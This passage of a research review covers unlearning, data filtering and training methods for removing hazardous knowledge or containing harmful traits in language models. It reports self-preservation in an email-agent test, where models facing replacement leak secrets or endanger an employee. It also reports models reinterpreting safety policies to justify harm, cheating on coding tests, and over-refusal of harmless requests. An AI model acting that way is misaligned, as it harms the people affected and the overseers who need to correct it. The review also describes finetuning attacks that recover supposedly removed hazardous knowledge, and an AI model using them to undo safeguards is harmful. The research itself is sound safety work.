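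A low test score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the new weights contain no trace of which year is right. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

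I(U(θ), Y) = 0

A toy model shows why the difference matters. Let a model's performance on fact i be g·rᵢ, where rᵢ stores the fact, g is a gate that all the facts share, and every value starts at 1. Unlearning can reduce performance to zero either by closing the gate (g = 0) or by erasing every fact (rᵢ = 0). Suppose someone then finetunes the model on a few of the facts. If unlearning closed the gate, the gradient for every rᵢ is zero at first, because it is proportional to g, but the gradient for g is not. Training therefore reopens the gate, which also restores the facts missing from the finetuning data. If unlearning erased the facts instead, training restores only the ones in the finetuning data.

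Deeb and Roger built their test on this difference. They divided the facts to be forgotten into five groups and unlearned all of them, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. In their main datasets, that meant 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. One dataset held the years of major events in the 20th century, and knowing some of these years doesn't help anyone guess the others. The result is a ratio:

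recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

The researchers applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. This ratio of accuracies slightly overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one scores 57% after retraining, the ratio is 0.88, but the unlearned model has recovered 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 0.80. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning did not help much, since retraining still brought back most of the event dates even when RMU had been run so strongly that accuracy on retained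 subjects fell to 25%.

Earlier tests had been more favorable to unlearning. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, which did barely better than chance on the unlearned models. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers also failed after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. But the search covered only two questions, and neither test changes the weights, so if unlearning had only blocked access to the knowledge, neither could have removed the block.

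*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which finetuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities after unlearning with RMU. Unrelated examples can't teach a model the hazardous facts, so it must have kept them.

Retraining can show that knowledge is hidden, but it can't prove that it is gone. A method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, which rules out a skill such as coding. The result also depends on how the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays by finetuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods but stayed high for the third, RMU. Tests that teach a model invented facts may therefore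 make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

### How much text it takes to relearn biology

For a broad subject, researchers can measure how much text a model needs to regain the skill. Shilov and colleagues finetuned each of their Wikipedia models on equal parts of biology and other text until its loss on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything. To compare this with unlearning, they applied RMU to the model trained on everything.

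| Method | Finetuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The full Wikipedia dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the strictly filtered and masked models needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model needed about a tenth. One would expect this if the first two had to learn most of the subject from scratch and the RMU model only had to undo a recent change. Shilov and colleagues had let RMU adjust only the feedforward weights in three of the model's 16 layers, which left any biology knowledge in the other 13 layers untouched.

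The experiment does not show that masking is more durable than filtering. The masked model was slightly worse on general subjects, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers repeated the relearning test on earlier versions of the filtered models whose general performance matched the masked model's. In that comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered one, and it kept a lead over the strictly filtered one only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that masking had hidden part of the knowledge rather than removed it.

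The comparison tests only one unlearning method, with one group of settings, in a model with 254 million parameters. It also measures how well the models predict biology text in general, but someone who wants a single dangerous procedure might need far fewer than 92 million tokens to teach it to a filtered model.

### Recovery after deleting a module

Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of finetuning data and measured how much of the skill came back. In their test on children's stories, they finetuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. The scores are compute ratios, the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss:

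| Method | Removed topics, before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The filtered models had never trained on the removed topics, so their rise of 0.09 measures how much a model can learn from the new text alone. GRAM, which deletes a module, rose by the same amount. MaxEnt rose by 0.14 and ended almost level with a model that had never unlearned anything. The MaxEnt scores are uncertain by about 0.05 or 0.06, less than the final gap between MaxEnt and the other two methods. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 800 million weights, where finetuning on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, such as virology, reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning.

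GRAM's p_as setting, the probability that specialist text also changes the shared core, gives a more direct test of what makes a removal last. With p_as at 0, finetuning raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78, closing 29% of the gap with the ordinary model. With p_as at 1, it raised the score from 0.89 to 0.97, closing 73% of the gap. The deleted modules were the same size in both cases, but the removal was less durable when the core had learned more from the specialist text.

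In the small model above, rᵢ = 0 for a skill that never entered the shared weights. There is no gate to reopen, so finetuning has to supply the facts. Unlearning starts from weights in which the facts are spread widely, and closing a gate is usually a much smaller change than erasing them all. Gradient descent tends to find the smaller change first, much as it finds the broad solution first in emergent misalignment.

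Larger GRAM and filtered models also recovered less. But the finetuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold, so this trend doesn't show how larger models would fare against someone whose resources grew too.

### Data filtering as the standard

Researchers use filtering as the standard for judging other removal methods because a model can't retain hidden knowledge of something it never learned. But Roland and colleagues expect even a filtered model to recover part of a skill if someone finetunes it on enough data. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, and its effectiveness depends on how accurate the labels are.

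Good labels are hard to get at scale. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for models with public weights, O'Brien and colleagues built a classifier for hazardous biology. According to Shilov and colleagues, it caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. If those rates held across the whole dataset, the filter removed about 3.5% of the data as hazardous text and about 4.5% that was harmless, and missed hazardous text equal to about 0.07%. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, the missed text would be about 700 million tokens. A stricter threshold would catch more hazardous text but also discard more harmless biology.

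### Attempts to make unlearning last

Much of the recent work on durable unlearning starts from negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the model less likely to give the answers in the forget set. If ρ is the current probability of such an answer divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 at the start, where ρ = 1, to 0.19 once the answer is a tenth as likely. The loss curve flattens as ρ approaches zero, so NPO damages the model less than gradient ascent does.

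The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that NPO leaves the weights in a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to them is enough to undo the unlearning. One remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model to stay unlearned even after the most harmful small change to its weights. The survey reports that NPO with this addition was as robust as a tamper-protection method that needs much more compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found the benefit inconsistent across settings. It tested its own addition, MCU, on three subjects: hazardous biology, cybersecurity and event dates. On all three, RMU models trained with MCU regained less accuracy through finetuning.

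*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a large improvement from another addition, BECON. After NPO, Zephyr-7B answered 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Finetuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised this to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured in the original model. With BECON, the same finetuning left accuracy at 36%.

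An attack with only sixty samples is weak, however, and stronger attacks have defeated many earlier methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of unlearning methods, including some that their inventors had presented as robust, by finetuning all the weights on hazardous biology. None prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. A method that holds at one learning rate can fail at another, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a determined person would also fail.

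A removal is easier to maintain when the developer keeps control of the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, K-FADE, withstood finetuning. But the developer can save the change that K-FADE makes to the weights and add it again after each round of finetuning. This lowered scores on hazardous biology even in models finetuned directly on the forget set. The approach suits a service where customers upload data and the company runs the training, but it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

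*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead transfers what the model should keep to a new network. Lee and colleagues first suppress a skill in a trained model, the teacher, with RMU, MaxEnt or a form of gradient ascent. They then train a student network with random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's predictions. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its outputs is unlikely to transfer. Lee and colleagues conclude that this makes unlearning more robust. They compared the students with models trained on filtered data, in one experiment on Korean and English and another on arithmetic.

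Distillation takes about as much compute as pretraining again, because the students trained on the same dataset as the original models and for the same number of steps. Its advantage over filtering is that the student's data can include text on the unwanted subject, since the student learns from the predictions of a teacher whose skill has been suppressed. However, the student will learn any of the skill that still shows in those predictions, so the first step has to suppress it thoroughly.

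### When unlearning spreads

Unlearning is a kind of finetuning on narrow data, and its effects can generalize too. The loss of introductory virology in Li and colleagues' model is a mild case. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious one, in which the researchers unlearned a safety behavior instead of a subject. They wanted a model that would stop refusing requests in one area but keep refusing elsewhere, which a company doing security research might also want. They collected a model's own refusals in that area (620 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in the cybersecurity experiment) and used NPO to make them less likely. The training data contained no harmful answers.

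The table gives refusal scores for the Mistral model, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last column, the researchers added examples of refusals from the other areas, along with ordinary harmless requests, as a retain set:

| Area tested | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | General safety refusals unlearned | General safety, with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
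| General safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals affected mainly one other area. Unlearning general safety refusals weakened refusals in every area, and the cybersecurity score fell even lower than the score in the target area. Accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by only about one point, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the change. General safety unlearning had the same broad effect on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, whose bias score fell from 100 to 62. In the Mistral model, the retain set fully restored cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored refusals in the other areas.

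Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured refusals, not malicious answers to innocent questions. The result is closer to a broad loss of safety training, by the distinction drawn in the first emergent misalignment experiments. It shows that the effects of unlearning can spread in the same way as those of other finetuning, so unlearning needs the same tests outside the target area. It doesn't show that unlearning virology would make a model less inclined to refuse.

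The spread was partly predictable. Before unlearning, Mushtaq and colleagues computed a direction in the activations for each of the two target areas and compared it with the Mistral model's activations on prompts from the other areas. The cybersecurity direction was similar mainly to the activations on general safety prompts, while the general safety direction overlapped with the activations from every area. The damage after unlearning followed the same pattern. A developer could use this kind of comparison to decide which areas the retain set should cover.

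## What containment costs in capability

A method that contains a harmful trait can also make the model worse at something the developer wanted. This can happen in four ways, and a method that avoids one of them may still run into another:

| Cost | What goes wrong | Methods that have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The model needs more training to reach the same skill | Selective gradient masking, added safe data, GRAFT's anchor training |
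| Task learning | The model fails to learn what the finetuning data teach | KL penalty on the finetuning data, preventative steering in reinforcement learning |
| Wanted generalization | The model learns the task but doesn't apply it elsewhere | KL penalty on outside data, inoculation prompting |
| Entangled skills | Removing one skill damages related ones | Filtering, gradient masking, unlearning |

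Each kind of capability damage needs its own test. Checking only the finetuning task would miss lost generalization, and the average loss on general text can barely change even when the model gets worse at a single subject.

### Learning harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues measured task learning on harmless data, where a defense has no harm to prevent and can only get in the way. This matters to a company that finetunes models for customers, because it would probably apply the same defense to every dataset. The operators in their arithmetic task keep their usual meanings in one version and swap them in three others. The table gives the share of correct answers:

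| Training | Usual operators | Swapped operators (three versions) | Faroese questions | Math, by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0–1% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | 37.0% | 30–38% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0–1% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 36.8% | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9% | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% random safe data | 35.9% | 29–38% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
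| 5% selected safe data | 37.1% | 33–38% | 40.3% | Not tested |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the swapped versions. The original model gives the swapped answers almost no probability, so learning them raises the penalty sharply. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn more, but in the medical experiment, a penalty weak enough not to interfere with task learning removed only about half of the spread.

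The original model couldn't answer the Faroese questions either, but the penalty did no harm there, possibly because each answer is a short passage from a text supplied with the question. The model can already find such passages in other languages, whereas the swapped arithmetic requires answers it had learned to treat as wrong. A developer therefore can't tell from a starting score of zero whether a KL penalty will block learning. The penalty, steering and the inoculation prompt all improved the Faroese score, and did so again when the researchers repeated the runs.

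Steering failed only in reinforcement learning. At a strength of 5, which had worked well in supervised finetuning, math accuracy fell from 66% to 38%, but at a strength of 1 it stayed at 66%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and it probably writes fewer correct solutions to reinforce when the vector pushes it toward evil. The KL penalty's three-point shortfall is less clear, because the test had only 100 problems.

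None of these defenses takes much extra computing. Kaczér and colleagues describe the overhead of the KL penalty and the inoculation prompt as negligible. Computing a steering vector took less than an hour on one processor, and adding 5% safe data lengthens training by about 5%.

### The compute penalty of gradient masking

Methods that act during pretraining are more expensive, because even a small slowdown applies to the longest and costliest stage of training. Shilov and colleagues measured the slowdown from selective gradient masking in their Wikipedia experiment. As with the compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use, they converted the masked model's loss ℓ into C(ℓ), the training compute at which an ordinary model reaches the same loss. The penalty is the shortfall from the compute of the full run:

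penalty = 1 − C(ℓ) / C_full

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on every other subject. On general subjects, Shilov and colleagues report a 5% penalty for masking in their detailed calculation and a 6% slowdown in their summary. A training run of 100 days would take about 105 or 106 days. The filters have negative penalties because the filtered models spent more of their training on general subjects.

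Masking has another drawback if the developer also wants a version of the model that knows biology, for example for vetted researchers. Even before the deletion, the masked model learned biology so inefficiently that its penalty on the subject was 85%. Reserving more hidden units for biology and letting biology texts change some of the shared weights reduced this to 30%. With these changes, the penalty on biology after the deletion was 88%, somewhat below what filtering achieves. A developer therefore has to choose between a better specialist model and more thorough removal.

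All these figures come from models with at most 254 million weights, so the slowdown in a commercial model could be larger or smaller. Roland and colleagues also describe drawbacks that a compute penalty doesn't measure. Their modules increase the number of active weights in the feedforward layers by up to 10%, and they warn that using the method in production would take significant engineering effort.

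### Damage to neighboring subjects

The weak filter removed only biology articles, but the model did as poorly on medicine, chemistry and the environment as if it had been trained with 7% less compute. Biology articles evidently teach some of what a model needs for those subjects. Shilov and colleagues expect a greater loss from a perfect filter, which would also remove the biology in articles on other topics.

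More precise labels can reduce this loss of capability. Filters usually discard whole documents, so they can remove a long article on farming because of one medical paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead trained a classifier to label single tokens, to try to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. In one version of their method, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also hides those tokens from the model.

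Researchers trained models with 521 million weights after filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the data. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did. In models with 1.8 billion weights, hiding the tokens left the model as weak on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

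The large models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology, which is close to the removed subject, but didn't lower their scores on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

### Wanted traits that stop spreading

A KL penalty on prompts outside the training domain seems to stop both harmful behavior and wanted habits, such as answering in French, from spreading. Inoculation prompting can cause a milder version of this problem, because the model may also tie the wanted trait to the training instruction.

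One remedy is to vary the wording of the instruction across examples, so that no single wording becomes a cue. Riché and Warncke found that this sometimes brought back the wanted trait, but often made the method much worse at suppressing the unwanted one. The clean examples in stratified inoculation are a better remedy on the present evidence, since they improved both retention of the wanted trait and suppression of the unwanted one. However, the developer must be able to identify some clean data.

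### Is the tradeoff inherent?

Azarbal and colleagues report a consistent tradeoff between capabilities and alignment. Other comparisons of methods have also found a tradeoff frontier, with no single best method. Roland and colleagues list eight competing goals, from performance on general text to memory use, and conclude that no method is best on all of them.

Shared representations are one reason to expect a tradeoff. Suppose a model represents a wanted skill along a direction u in its activations and an unwanted skill along v, both of length 1. Removing everything along v leaves

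u − (u·v)v

which has a squared length of 1 − (u·v)². If the two directions are at right angles, the wanted skill loses nothing. If u·v is 0.6, it keeps only 64% of its squared length. A method that removes less of v would spare more of the wanted skill but also more of the unwanted one.

Whether this loss is avoidable depends on why the skills overlap. Sometimes both skills require the same facts, as with making vaccines and biological weapons. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also be able to reconstruct removed knowledge by combining harmless facts it kept. Preventing this would mean removing still more ordinary science. No training method can keep a fact for one purpose and erase it for another, although a developer can restrict who gets the version of the model that has it.

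In other cases the overlap is an accident of the data. A model doesn't need to agree with users' mistakes to find greatest common divisors. In Riché and colleagues' setups, a model finetuned on clean data has the wanted trait without the unwanted one, so a single network can hold that combination. It is hard to reach from mixed data, but better methods could make it easier.

Selected safe data is the best evidence that training can contain a behavior with little loss of capability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it contained emergent misalignment while largely preserving the narrow behavior, and it didn't noticeably slow the learning of swapped arithmetic or Faroese. Generic safe data can leave conditional misalignment, but that is a failure of containment rather than a loss of capability. Token filtering also achieved a better tradeoff than document filtering, which had seemed to set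 the limit. The best results from the methods tested so far therefore can't establish that a tradeoff is unavoidable.

Trends with model size are also encouraging. Leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues' models grew, and token filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion weights. Both trends concern how thoroughly a method removes the unwanted subject, and it is less clear whether larger models also lose less of their wanted skills. Roland and colleagues found that performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's up to 5 billion weights, but they didn't track neighboring subjects such as medicine separately.

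On this evidence, some loss of capability seems unavoidable when a developer removes knowledge that useful work also depends on. For dispositions such as malice or sycophancy, the losses seen so far seem to come more from flaws in particular methods.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control and alignment as separate problems. They define capability control as hard limits on what a system can do, which should hold in every context and against people who try to get around them. Alignment means following human intentions and values, which depend on context. An explanation that suits a chemistry class may be dangerous elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational.

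The "alignment tax" is the performance, time and computing power that a developer gives up to make a model safe. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the loss in performance. Their main evidence is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. This shows that restrictions can reduce performance, but not that they cause most of the loss, and the paper doesn't include an experiment that separates the effect of capability control from other causes.

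Siddiqui and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge should be removed even from a perfectly aligned model, because the model still has to judge context, and users can lie about it. One objection is that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that imperfect removal still helps because most attackers have limited resources. They recommend combining limits on the training data, changes to the weights, and filters around the finished system, because any one of them can fail.

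Existing methods divide the same way. Filtering, gradient masking and removable modules mostly target subjects, and their main drawbacks are the compute they use and the damage to skills entangled with those subjects. Defenses against emergent misalignment target a disposition, and their main drawbacks are that the model learns tasks poorly and loses some useful generalization. The two goals also call for opposite kinds of generalization, because a developer wants to remove a dangerous skill without affecting anything else but wants honesty to spread to every topic.

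### Making good traits spread

Anthropic has tried to control how far good traits spread by adding a stage between pretraining and finetuning. In this stage, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The documents cover both the intended behavior and the reasons for it. The models then go through ordinary finetuning on examples of good behavior.

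A toy experiment shows what the extra stage does. Researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's attributed them to pro-American values. The researchers then finetuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both explanations fit the cheese data equally well, so the documents had changed the model's inductive bias.

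They then tested a more serious case. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The finetuning data contained only short conversations, with no such scenarios. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
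| Finetuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink in large training runs. With enough finetuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the extra stage.

Explanations also seem to make rules generalize better. The researchers compared a spec containing only five core rules with two longer versions, one that added explanations and one that added many detailed subrules. With only the core rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%.

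In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, which were either built by others or already used at OpenAI. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

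In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers used the mixed-topic conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly.

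This broad change caused no measured loss of capability. Accuracy on a test of graduate-level science rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and the success rate on realistic software tasks rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. The model became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%. The added refusals don't explain the gains, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

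The training may also help contain harmful traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues took the trained model and an earlier version from before this reinforcement learning, and finetuned both on the same bad medical advice. Both learned it, and their scores on a health test fell by 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. On a test of general misalignment, the trained model's score fell by only 0.08, while the earlier version's fell by 0.36. But ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, which this comparison can't rule out because the earlier version had received neither kind.

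Methods that spread good traits can spread bad ones just as well. The cheese experiment worked for either set of values, so a mistake in a spec could affect behavior on every topic. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that training which makes a character hard to change could also entrench an undesirable one.

### Do narrowing tools also narrow good traits?

A tool that limits all change should limit good traits as well as bad ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest about health while using a KL penalty on prompts about other topics. If the original model tended to bluff on those topics, more honest answers would raise the penalty, which would hold back honesty the developer wanted to spread. Stopping training early has the same problem, because it weakens whatever the model is learning. These are predictions, since neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI experiments included such limits.

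Tools that target one trait should do less damage. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation on two models with 6.9 billion weights whose pretraining had already aimed at aligned behavior, and on a third without such pretraining. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, so the earlier training didn't interfere with it. The test is weaker evidence on whether inoculation preserves the good traits that pretraining had added. It measured those traits poorly, since all three models were about equally misaligned without inoculation.

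Filtering may also remove knowledge that a model needs to handle a dangerous subject well. Earlier studies found that models are harder to align on toxic requests if their pretraining data contained less toxic text. Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine by training their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering generalized badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

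Refusing is easy after token filtering, possibly because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. The filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered one at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about another.
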